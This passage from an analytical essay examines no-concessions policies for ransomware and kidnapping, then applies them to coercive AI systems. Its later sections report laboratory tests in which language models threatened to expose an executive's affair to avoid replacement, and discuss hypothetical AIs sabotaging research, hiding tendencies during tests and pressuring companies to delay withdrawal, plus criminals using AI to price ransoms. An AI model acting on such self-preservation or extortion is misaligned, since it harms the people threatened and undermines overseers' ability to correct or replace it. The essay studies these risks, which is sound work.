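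Another option is to begin the ban only once hospitals meet a standard for backups, so that they have a realistic alternative to paying. However, this could give hospitals that want to keep the option of paying a reason to delay meeting the standard, and it would leave the least prepared hospitals as the most attractive targets. A fixed starting date, with money to meet the standard by then, would reduce both problems.

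Backups alone would not be enough, because a hospital still has to treat patients while it restores its data. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that the British government has urged organizations to keep offline backups, rehearse their recovery and test plans for working without computers for long periods. For a hospital, this could mean printed medication records, paper forms for ordering tests and agreements with nearby laboratories. McGlave and colleagues also call for minimum security standards and required planning for attacks. Such plans can help in the first days, before a decryption key or a backup is likely to have restored everything. Dameff and colleagues would also treat an attack as a regional disaster, so that neighboring hospitals could prepare for the extra patients.

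### What Britain plans for the NHS

The Cabinet Office announcement mentions no waiver for hospitals. A year earlier, on December 17, 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the government had not made a final decision on exemptions, according to Parallel Parliament. The National Security Bill could still include a waiver for hospitals.

The ban may change less for NHS hospitals than it appears to, because the government already had a policy against using taxpayers' money for ransoms. Putting that policy into law should make the refusal to pay more credible, particularly if managers face personal penalties.

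Hospitals also avoid the problem caused by keeping the list of infrastructure operators secret. Attackers have no reason to spare a victim if they can't tell whether it is allowed to pay. Martin reports that the government gave no answer when asked about this. A gang can easily recognize an NHS hospital, but it may not know whether the ban covers a private company that supplies one.

Synnovis is a supplier to public hospitals. In the consultation, 62 percent of respondents wanted the ban on ransom payments to include suppliers to public bodies and critical infrastructure, and 27 percent did not. The Home Office said in 2025 that it was still considering how to treat them, and the 2026 announcement doesn't settle the question. If suppliers remain free to pay, a gang could still halt a hospital's blood tests and collect a ransom by attacking the company that runs them. If the ban includes suppliers,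 small ones will need the same help with backups and recovery as the hospitals that depend on them.

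## When the attacker can tell who will pay

A refusal policy can deter attacks even if a few victims would secretly break it, as long as attackers can't tell which ones. Attackers who can identify these victims have reason to attack them, even though most others would refuse to pay. Kidnappers have often learned who would pay. Ransomware gangs now use AI to study stolen records, but they mostly learn how much a victim could pay rather than whether it would.

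### How a signal sorts victims

Suppose a ban covers 100 organizations and ten of them would secretly pay. As in the earlier kidnapping example, the ransom is $400,000 and each attempt costs $60,000, so attacks are profitable only if more than 15 percent of victims pay. A gang that cannot tell who will pay collects from 10 percent of its victims, so it loses an average of $20,000 per attack and should stop.

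Suppose the gang has a signal, such as a pattern in companies' accounts, that flags 80 percent of the secret payers and 10 percent of the refusers. That gives it 17 targets: eight payers (47 percent) and nine refusers. The gang can spend about $1 million attacking all 17 and collect $3.2 million. Only two of the other 83 organizations would pay, so it leaves them alone.

In general, let s be the share of victims who would secretly pay, t the share of payers the signal flags, and f the share of refusers it flags. The payment rate among flagged victims is then

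ts / (ts + f(1 − s))

A much less accurate signal would still be useful. In this example, a signal only has to be about 1.6 times as likely to flag a payer as it is to flag a refuser, and the one above is eight times as likely.

Whether sorting helps the refusers depends on what the gang would have done without it:

| | 10 secret payers | 20 secret payers |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations attacked without the signal | 0 | 100 |
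| Organizations attacked with the signal | 17 | 24 |
| Refusers among those 17 or 24 | 9 of 90 | 8 of 80 |
| Secret payers among them | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 |

With 20 secret payers, blind attacks are profitable, so the gang attacks everyone. Using the signal, it skips 72 of the 80 refusers. With ten secret payers, blind attacks had already stopped, and the signal puts nine previously safe refusers at risk. In both cases, most secret payers can no longer hide among the refusers.

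Better prediction also changes who suffers when someone pays. When attackers can't tell who will pay, each secret payer raises the average payment rate and puts everyone who refuses at greater risk. A gang that could predict payment perfectly would attack only payers, although their ransoms would still help fund it.

The gang may have to break in before it can see the signal, because the most useful records are inside the victim's network. Suppose breaking in accounts for $20,000 of the $60,000 cost of each attack. The gang could break into all 100 organizations, read their files and finish only the 17 most promising attacks. It would spend $2.68 million and still collect $3.2 million. The other 83 organizations would be broken into but would not receive a ransom demand. This strategy would stop being profitable if a break-in cost more than about $26,000.

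### Argentina's companies

Guerrillas in Argentina in the early 1970s could tell which victims were likely to bring payment by finding out who employed them. The government refused to make concessions, so the guerrillas turned to companies. According to Jenkins, they kidnapped corporate executives in May 1971, and the company met their demand to fund charitable work, such as giving out food in poor neighborhoods.

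The next kidnappers demanded that the government release prisoners and that a company rehire workers it had fired and spend $1 million on shoes and school supplies for poor children. The government refused and sent out search parties, and the hostage died in a rescue attempt. In 1972 another group of kidnappers asked for cash and got it. Guerrillas had been wary of asking for cash because they did not want to look like common criminals. Ransom demands soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

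Argentina had banned private ransoms, but the authorities rarely interfered when companies negotiated. Guerrillas could therefore see that the ban would not stop a company from paying. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the guerrillas seized local employees instead, because the companies had the same obligation to negotiate for them. After kidnappers held one Coca-Cola executive for ransom, other kidnappers took two more in quick succession. This is consistent with guerrillas returning to companies that paid, but Jenkins does not say whether Coca-Cola paid.

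He suggests that the government's hard line and the companies' payments may together have diverted kidnappings instead of deterring them. But guerrillas who needed money would probably have noticed rich companies anyway. The case shows that kidnappers can find the victims who pay, but it doesn't show how many kidnappings the government's refusal diverted, because there is no count of those a softer government would have faced.

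### Governments that paid in secret

Governments can pay secretly too. The Tupamaros held Geoffrey Jackson, the British ambassador to Uruguay, for eight months in 1971. They released him although the Uruguayan government had freed no prisoners, so the case looked like a victory for refusing concessions. The Tupamaros said they no longer needed a hostage because 106 of their comrades had escaped from prison a few days earlier.

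In 2002 *The Telegraph* reported another explanation, which Jenkins repeats without confirming. According to the newspaper, Chile's president, Salvador Allende, had brokered a secret deal that included a payment of £42,000. If so, the Tupamaros knew about the payment 31 years before the public did. A secret payment can preserve a government's reputation with other kidnappers while showing the group it pays that its refusal is not firm. It can also mislead researchers, who may count the case as evidence that refusal works. The Tupamaros had little time to use what they had learned, because the security forces crushed them in 1972.

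The kidnappers in Lebanon had more time. When the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, their patron, the kidnappers released American hostages one at a time and seized others. Jenkins calls the captives a "bank account". By releasing them gradually, the captors could test after each delivery whether Washington would trade again, instead of having to predict whether it was a secret payer.

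Until late 1986, when the press revealed the arms sales and the arrangement collapsed, kidnappers elsewhere knew only that Washington publicly refused to make concessions. The scandal gave all of them a reason to doubt that policy. But the captors in Lebanon also held Americans for reasons that had nothing to do with arms. Hostages made them important in the country's civil war and protected them from American retaliation, and they wanted Kuwait to release their imprisoned comrades. They might therefore have kept taking Americans even if Washington had never traded arms for hostages.

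Concessions can be hard to recognize because governments disguise them. After the Tupamaros kidnapped Dan Mitrione in 1970, American officials considered presenting a ransom as a "reward for information". In Spain, Basque separatists who had seized the West German consul general wanted leniency for six comrades on trial. They released him after a secret deal. The court sentenced the six to death, and the dictator Francisco Franco promptly reduced the sentences to prison terms.

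Hijackers who took an American airliner to Lebanon in 1985 demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations, saying that this had nothing to do with the hijacking, and released 700 more after the last hostages went free. The US government could still say that its only concession was a promise not to retaliate against Lebanon.

Kidnappers can also suspect a deal when there was none. Jenkins reports that some terrorists believed successful rescues and escapes were cover stories for ransoms. A government that refuses to pay can therefore look like a secret payer, as the nine flagged refusers do in the model. It has no easy way to correct the mistake, because a government that had paid would also deny it.

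### Ransoms based on stolen records

A ransomware gang can learn more about its victims than these kidnappers could, because it often steals the victims' financial records. Those records can help the gang decide whom to pursue and how much to demand.

In Cartwright and colleagues' model, a gang earns more when it knows how much each victim will pay. In the earlier example, some victims will pay up to 300 for their files and others only 75. If there are equal numbers of each, a gang that can't tell them apart does best by demanding 300 from everyone. Half pay, and it collects an average of 150 per victim. A gang that can tell them apart demands the most each will pay and collects an average of 187.5. Every victim then recovers their files, but the payment rate doubles and the gang earns 25 percent more.

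A criminal did something like this with Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes attacks on at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, health care providers and emergency services. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, without encrypting anything. The criminal used Claude to break into networks, calculate a suitable ransom from the stolen financial records, and write ransom notes that quoted each victim's figures and cited regulations the victim might have broken. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, with deadlines of two or three days.

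Claude also drew up a "profit plan" for each victim, with options that included selling the data to other criminals or blackmailing the people named in it. Anthropic published a simulated example, which lists an organization's cash holdings, the black-market value of its data and the estimated chance that extortion would succeed.

That last estimate is the kind of signal in the sorting model, but it comes from a simulation, and there is no evidence that such estimates are accurate. The criminal picked targets by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, so the analysis came after the break-in. Anthropic banned the accounts involved but did not report how many victims paid.

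The other options in the plans matter because they give the attacker some benefit even when a victim refuses to pay. If selling a refuser's data brings in $24,000 on average, the break-even payment rate in the example falls from 15 to about 9.6 percent. Attacking a group with 10 percent secret payers then becomes slightly profitable, even if the attacker cannot tell who they are.

Other gangs have since described more specialized tools. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies told the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026) that a gang called TITAN advertises an AI system that searches stolen files for signs of tax evasion and whatever would most damage the victim's reputation, then calculates the largest ransom the victim can certainly afford. TITAN says the system processes up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. The gang may be exaggerating to frighten victims. But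 leaked chats show members of another gang, The Gentlemen, privately discussing a similar use of AI, so gangs probably are interested in such tools.

Both gangs planned to use their own AI models, and TITAN says it also runs its system on its own machines. A company such as Anthropic can close a criminal's account but can't switch off a model running on the criminal's computers.

A gang can also base its demand on what the data would be worth to someone else. FulcrumSec, which stole data from the drug company Novo Nordisk, first demanded $25 million. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the gang said that a team of AI agents had analyzed the company's private models and that the stolen data could save competitors three to five years of development. The gang could earn that kind of money from a sale only if a competitor were willing to buy stolen secrets. The estimate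 may have been meant mainly to alarm the company.

An insurance policy would be an even better guide to what a victim can pay, because it shows the most the insurer will cover. If gangs read these policies, that could help explain why insured victims in the Dutch study paid more, though other explanations are possible.

### Knowing the price without getting paid

A large demand aimed at a particular company can still fail. *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In* (Hinton, 2026) describes the n0n gang, whose server the security company SOCRadar found open to the internet in September. The gang used an AI coding agent to write and repair hundreds of attack scripts, but people directed its operations, and there is no evidence that AI set its ransoms. In October it named 38 maritime and logistics companies, demanded between $0.4 million and $28 million from each, and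 gave them seven days. It marked none of them as having settled and published all 38.

SOCRadar checked 55 of the gang's bitcoin addresses and found no payments, but it did not have every victim's address, so it may have missed some payments. The gang's website listed five anonymous victims as having paid, though one entry appears to be a test.

The gang could afford many failed attacks. It had spent just over $7,200 on AI services by late October, and its smallest maritime demand was more than 50 times that amount. The $7,200 excludes the criminals' own time and other expenses, but a gang has less need to predict who will pay when attacks are that cheap.

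For a while, n0n also charged victims 10 percent of the ransom to open a negotiation page, before they could see what it had stolen. Whether or not the gang intended it, such a fee identifies likely payers without requiring the gang to understand their accounts, because only victims seriously considering payment will send it. Economists call this screening. The fee may also drive away victims who would have paid after seeing proof of the theft. In October the gang stopped negotiating and demanded full payment before a deadline.

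A victim's past behavior may be a better sign of whether it will pay than its wealth, since a rich company may have excellent backups and a firm policy against paying, while a poorer one may have paid before. The leaked chats of the Silent Ransom Group identified victims who had paid for secrecy, and any other gang could read them. Emails in which managers discuss paying through a foreign subsidiary would reveal even more. However, none of these cases shows a gang correctly predicting which victims would break a legal ban.

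### When a blanket rule still helps

A rule that binds everyone can still deter a gang that sorts its victims, but only if it changes what the likely payers do. In the example with ten secret payers, strengthening the resolve of the other 90 organizations would achieve nothing, because they would refuse anyway. The rule has to turn at least seven of the ten into real refusers. If those seven still look like payers, the gang will flag the same 17 organizations, but only two or three will pay, or about 14 percent, which is just below the break-even rate.

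Penalties are one way to do this, but a gang that can read a company's accounts can lower its demand to offset them. The company in the earlier example would lose £5 million by refusing. If the authorities uncover one secret payment in four, a £16 million fine makes paying a £1 million ransom no better than refusing, but the gang could ask for less. To rule out every ransom, the average penalty has to match the full £5 million loss, which would require a £20 million fine. If audits uncovered three payments in four, a fine of about £6.7 million would be enough.

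Auditors could concentrate on organizations that resemble likely payers, as a gang would, and they can demand the financial records that a gang has to steal. Compulsory reporting of attacks would help them decide where to look, but a company that intends to pay illegally has a strong reason not to report the attack. The Cabinet Office says that just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the past year, and it thinks significant cases go unreported. Its announcement does not mention audits.

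A ban could also make companies that pay secretly more vulnerable to further extortion. The gang can threaten to expose the illegal payment as well as the stolen data, and if exposure would bring an £8 million fine, it can demand a second ransom for its silence. Companies that foresee this have another reason to refuse the first demand, but those that don't may be worth more to the gang than before the ban. Jenkins warns that outlawing ransoms for hostages could drive negotiations underground, leaving the authorities knowing less about them than the kidnappers do.

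Making payment difficult avoids some of these problems. A school district could require an outside official to approve any unusual transfer, and the government could ban banks, insurers and professional negotiators from assisting with ransom payments. Managers who wanted to pay would then need help from people who had no stake in hiding the payment. These rules are similar to Schelling's time lock on a bank vault, which prevents staff from opening the vault even under threat.

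Better prediction makes this kind of commitment more effective. A gang that reads the district's files would learn that its managers can't send the money, just as it would learn that a company has working backups. A public promise to refuse does little to deter a gang if the same files show the managers planning to pay. The benefit of better prediction is smaller when attackers see the information only after breaking in, since by then they may already have copied data they can sell.

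### Britain's unpublished list

Deterrence can also fail because attackers don't know who is forbidden to pay. Britain plans to ban ransom payments by infrastructure operators, but it will tell only the operators themselves that the ban covers them. Martin quotes a BBC report that the government "will not publish a definitive list for security reasons". The concern is probably that a list of the organizations the country most depends on would also help a hostile state that wanted to cause damage rather than collect a ransom.

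A gang can't avoid companies covered by a payment ban if it can't tell which ones they are. Suppose it is choosing among 100 similar companies. The ban covers 40 of them, and 5 percent of those would secretly pay. Of the other 60, 30 percent would pay. With a published list of the covered companies, the gang would attack only the other 60. Without one, it expects 20 percent of the whole group to pay, which is above its break-even rate, so it attacks all 100. The 40 covered companies then suffer the harm of refusing, and the ban doesn't deter attacks on them.

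Secrecy would be better if the ban covered most of the group. With 80 companies covered and 20 free to pay, the average payment rate would be 10 percent, and a gang that couldn't tell the companies apart would attack none of them. A published list of the covered companies would expose the other 20 to attack. But infrastructure operators are a small minority of the companies a gang might attack, so the first example is closer to Britain's situation.

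Gangs will be able to guess some of the list. The Cabinet Office gives power stations and transport hubs as examples, and most attackers would know that a power station isn't an ordinary business. They may be unsure about less familiar companies, such as a software firm that a railway depends on. A gang that broke into such a company's systems might find the government's letter telling the company that the ban applied to it. That could persuade the gang to give up, but only after the break-in, and only if it believed the company would obey.

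Britain could reduce the uncertainty without naming every operator, by publishing precise categories or by letting operators announce that they are banned from paying. But companies outside the ban could easily make the same claim falsely. Gangs would soon learn to ignore such claims unless they could check them, and the simplest way to check would be to consult the list that the government wants to keep secret.

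## What carries over to coercive AI systems

In the real extortion cases described so far, people ran the operation and stood to receive the money, even when AI did much of the work. An AI system could also make threats for its own ends, as language models have done in laboratory tests. A rule against giving in would still remove the reward for such threats. But fear of arrest, which did the most to stop kidnappers, may have little effect on an AI system. A single threat could also do far more damage.

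### Blackmail in laboratory tests

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 work at a fictional company with access to internal emails (Fortune, 2025). The emails showed that the company planned to replace the model and that an executive was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if the company replaced it.

Anthropic tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. According to the news site iAfrica, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80 percent and DeepSeek R1 79 percent. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading models. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals.

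These rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had deliberately limited the options, forcing models into "binary choices between failure and harm". A model in a real company could usually complain, ask for a review or look for another solution. The rates also describe models from 2025, which newer ones have replaced.

A model might also suspect that the situation is a test. It could then behave better than it would in reality, or it could treat the emails as a story and play the villain. Anthropic partly blames its models' bad behavior on the dystopian science fiction in their training data, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*

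The tests measured how often models made threats. No real executive had to decide whether to give in, so the rates don't show how often blackmail would work or whether a company rule against giving in would have discouraged it.

The threshold model suggests that such a rule would have to be very strict, because an AI system that expects to be replaced anyway has little to lose by making a threat. If each attempt to extort the equivalent of $400,000 cost the system only $400, it would break even if one victim in a thousand gave in.

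### Making threats harmless

Most theorists have studied a different situation, in which an AI agent manages someone's affairs and another agent threatens it. The owner could build the AI agent never to give in. This commitment might be more credible than a government's pledge, because the other side could inspect the program.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann, a researcher on AI conflict, calls a policy of refusing to give in to threats "threatener-hostile" because it makes threats less profitable. He warns that threateners might punish agents that adopt it, to discourage others from doing the same. He doesn't consider this objection decisive and says refusal may still prove valuable. A threatener would gain little from punishing the only such agent it meets, but might gain a lot if it expects to face thousands.

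Baumann's alternative is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent already values. In his example, Bob might threaten to kill Alice, so she gives herself a strong desire to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If Alice refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive.

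Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Suppose an agent gives in to 30 percent of threats, losing 400 each time, and the threatener carries out the rest, causing a loss of 900 each time. The agent's average loss is 750 per threat. With a perfect surrogate goal, the agent still gives in 30 percent of the time, but the threats it refuses do no harm, so its average loss falls to 120. The threatener collects an average of 120 per threat either way. A surrogate goal greatly reduces the victim's loss but does nothing to deter threats. Under a no-concessions policy, the victim instead accepts larger losses per threat in order to deter them.

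A surrogate goal is hard to design. It must not affect the agent's ordinary behavior, so Baumann chose an object that almost never occurs. It must also be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both goals by threatening to kill her.

Threatening the surrogate goal should also be about as easy and as profitable as threatening the original one. If it is harder, Bob will go back to threatening Alice's life, and if it is easier, she will face more extortion. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

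Bob must also believe that Alice cares about the sphere. But once she cares, she has a reason to keep it secret, since telling him invites threats. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the surrogate goal into an AI system from the start. Another theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that such an agent would have reason to undo the change or adopt another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals.

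In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as a threat to spend money on ads attacking the owner's business, and a threat to burn the same amount. A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to both equally often.

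They first tried explaining the idea in a prompt, which worked poorly. Training the models on suitable answers worked much better. So did a method that split the task into three separate conversations:

1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If so, it rewrites the message as an ordinary threat.
3. It answers the rewritten message without seeing the original.

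The separation matters because a model may give in less often if it has information showing that nobody will be hurt. This method also had the fewest side effects. When money might be burned but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' behavior by at most 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. But one older model, GPT-3.5, often refused to rewrite threats and gave usable answers in only 55 scenarios.

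The experiment shows that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, but not that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless threat. The technique also wouldn't help someone much if an AI system were blackmailing them, because people can't easily decide to care about platinum spheres.

### Agreements that improve every outcome

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a class of arrangements that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the two sides would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

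*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the worst outcome is when both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never concede on their own, because swerving always gives them more.

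Before playing, the two agree that their choices will only be signals, which determine what they then do:

| First player's signal | Second player's signal | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player signals "dare" and the second signals "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both signal "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The average payoff is −2.

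Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve and should make the same choices. Neither is worse off than before in any outcome, and a clash harms them much less.

In extortion, a clash occurs when the target refuses a demand. An agreement of this kind would reduce the harm from the clash without changing who has the stronger bargaining position. Like a surrogate goal, it wouldn't deter extortion. It might even encourage tougher demands if agents knew in advance that clashes would do little harm, much as insurance can raise ransoms.

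The two sides must also be able to make binding commitments together, which a government and a kidnapper can't do. AI agents that can read each other's programs might be able to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as usual but, if they would otherwise clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that safe improvements existed much more often in randomly generated games when the players could also pay each other. An AI system that blackmails an executive has made no such agreement with the company, so these results matter mainly for future conflicts between AI agents.

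### Rival commitments

Commitments can also cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. Each agent therefore gains by committing first, before it has learned much about the others.

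Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of some resource. One has committed to punish anyone who demands more than 50. The other has a different theory of fairness, under which it believes it deserves 60, and has committed to punish anyone who offers it less. Each regards the other as a bully, and when they meet, their commitments require them to punish each other.

A no-concessions policy is a commitment of the same kind. Schelling saw the same danger in commitments between people, though a human leader who regrets a pledge can usually abandon it. Kokotajlo thinks the danger may be greater with AI, because an AI system could change its own code to make a commitment almost unbreakable.

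Kokotajlo says he is not certain this is a big problem. More capable systems might foresee it and wait, although waiting lets others commit first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 online essay, proposed a way to keep small disagreements from escalating. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work when the two sides' demands overlapped only slightly.

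The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, has worked on such conflicts for years. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning to look for ways to prevent conflict between very powerful AI systems. The center now has a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements and another on how models develop malicious traits such as spite, sadism and a desire to punish.

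Those traits affect whether refusal works. An AI system that valued hurting people who defied it would gain from carrying out a threat, so refusing its demands would not remove its reason to make one.

### How an AI extortionist differs from a kidnapper

An AI system may predict what its target will do better than a kidnapper can, especially if it has read years of the target's emails. Against such a system, as against ransomware gangs that read stolen files, a refusal that the target can't secretly break is a better defense than a public promise alone.

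Arrest has no exact counterpart for AI systems, though a developer can, without a trial, shut down or retrain one that makes threats. But the possibility of being shut down prompted the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, so threatening a system with shutdown may provoke extortion as well as deter it. Longer sentences for kidnapping seem to have backfired similarly in Italy. A system running on computers outside the developer's control would be even harder to punish. If punishment is weak, deterrence depends more on refusing demands, and even a small chance of giving in becomes dangerous.

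If an AI system carried out a threat to cause a catastrophe, there might also be nobody left to benefit from the victim's reputation for refusing. A government that lets a hostage die can still hope that its reputation will protect other people from being kidnapped.

Suppose giving in would mean a loss of 1,000, a carried-out threat would mean a loss of 1,000,000, and the system would carry out half of the threats people refused. The average loss from refusing would then be 500,000 per threat. By the formula used for hostages, a policy of refusal would have to prevent more than 99.8 percent of threats to be better than giving in.

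However, this assumes that the loss from giving in is only 1,000. Baumann points out that extortion can make a malicious agent more powerful. If each concession also carried a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe of the same size, the expected loss from giving in would be about 101,000, and refusal would have to prevent only about 80 percent of threats. The case for refusing a very dangerous system therefore depends on what it demands, since paying it money may be much less harmful than giving it control of more computers.

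An AI system may also gain from carrying out a threat even if the victim concedes nothing. In Anthropic's scenario, exposing the affair might have removed the executive or delayed the system's replacement, even if the company refused to negotiate. Refusal deters less when the attacker benefits from the harm itself. Surrogate goals fail too, because they work only if the threatener has no independent reason to cause the harm, and a system whose goal is to remove the executive would not accept burning money as a substitute.

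One AI system can also threaten many people at once. Suppose a thousand companies use the same model, and it pressures each of them to postpone replacing it. Each company might lose little by agreeing, but together they would make the model much harder to withdraw. As with ransoms, this favors a rule that binds every company. However, companies that gave in to keep an embarrassing secret hidden would have a strong reason not to report that they had done so.

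The most hopeful difference is that developers can change an AI system's dispositions before anyone uses it, whereas governments can't retrain kidnappers. Because copies of a model share the same training, fixing a tendency to make threats could protect all its users, while an undetected flaw could endanger all of them. Tests like Anthropic's can reveal such a tendency, but a system that recognizes a test might hide the tendency. Even so, preventing it helps with every problem in this list, and doesn't depend on the target being resolute or on there being later rounds.

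### Separating threats from offers

A developer that adopted a no-concessions policy would have to define what counts as a threat. One common test is whether refusing would leave the target worse off than if the other side had never made contact. By this test, an AI system that says "Keep me running or I will expose your affair" is making a threat. A system that says "Give me computing time and I will show you a flaw in your security" is making an offer, because the developer can decline and be no worse off.

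The distinction between a threat and mutually beneficial trade becomes unclear when a system is already doing harm. If it has been secretly sabotaging research and asks for payment to stop, the request resembles a demand for protection money. But the developer may learn of the sabotage only because the system offered to stop. Baumann considers it difficult to distinguish the two automatically.

The wording of the rule matters too. If applied to AI, a ban on all contact like North Carolina's for ransomware would rule out deals that some safety researchers favor. A rule like the American hostage directive would allow talks but might still forbid payment.

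### Should developers make deals with AI systems?

The main proposal concerns AI systems that secretly have goals their developers didn't intend but are too weak to seize power. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, focuses on systems with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system would expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one, which might not share its goals either. So it could have a reason to help people guard against its successor.

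Under the proposal, the developer would donate money to a foundation that pursued the system's harmless aims. In return, the system might reveal evidence of its hidden goals, report security flaws or stop undermining safety research. The foundation would normally hold most of the money until better tools could show whether the system had done what it agreed to do.

Suppose a system thinks it has a 1 percent chance of getting everything it wants by rebelling, and values the payment it is offered at 5 percent of that. It should accept the deal if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that people will pay. If rebelling had a 10 percent chance of success, the same payment would be too small even if it were certain. This is why Redwood Research wants to make deals early.

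Supporters of deals also argue that refusing all of them leaves a system no peaceful way to pursue its goals. "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one," the law professor Peter Salib told Transformer. Payment could also lead a system to reveal information that tests miss. Under a no-concessions policy, a developer can punish or ignore a threat, but the system has no reason to admit to something the developer hasn't noticed.

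There is little evidence so far that payment changes what a system does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and in some versions offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behavior no more than letting it take its objection to Fish. Being able to complain to someone may have influenced that model more than the money did.

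Deals could also encourage the behavior they are meant to reveal. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 offer for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which could lead a system to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. Redwood Research suggests paying only systems that are scheming and able to help. This would avoid paying for false confessions, but an honest system would receive nothing.

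The comparison with ransom is imperfect. A kidnapper can choose the crime because it pays, whereas a model's goals come largely from training before anyone made it an offer. The risk that payment encourages more coercion grows if later models learn from their training data that earlier ones earned money by scheming. Paying for information that the developer can check is safer than paying a system to stop causing damage, because the system could demand more money by threatening more damage.

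It is also unclear who a deal would bind. A promise made in one conversation may not affect how the same model behaves in another. Salib also warns that a system that confesses may end up worse off, because its developer could then modify it or refuse to release it.

Redwood Research sees the credibility of developers' offers as the main obstacle. AI systems can't ordinarily enforce contracts in court, and developers have an obvious reason to fake an offer to get a confession. *Being honest with AIs*, also from Redwood Research, adds that people control much of what an AI system sees, so the system can't easily tell whether a promise is real. A foundation with independent trustees would help, because the system would then depend more on the trustees' honesty than on the developer's.

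Some researchers want developers to adopt formal honesty policies. A developer would attach a special label to genuine offers, never use it falsely, and compensate systems that it deceived in safety tests. This would make the developer's promises more believable, and might do the same for its refusals to give in to threats. But if developers stopped deceiving AI systems altogether, they would lose many of their current tests, including simulations like the one that revealed the blackmail.
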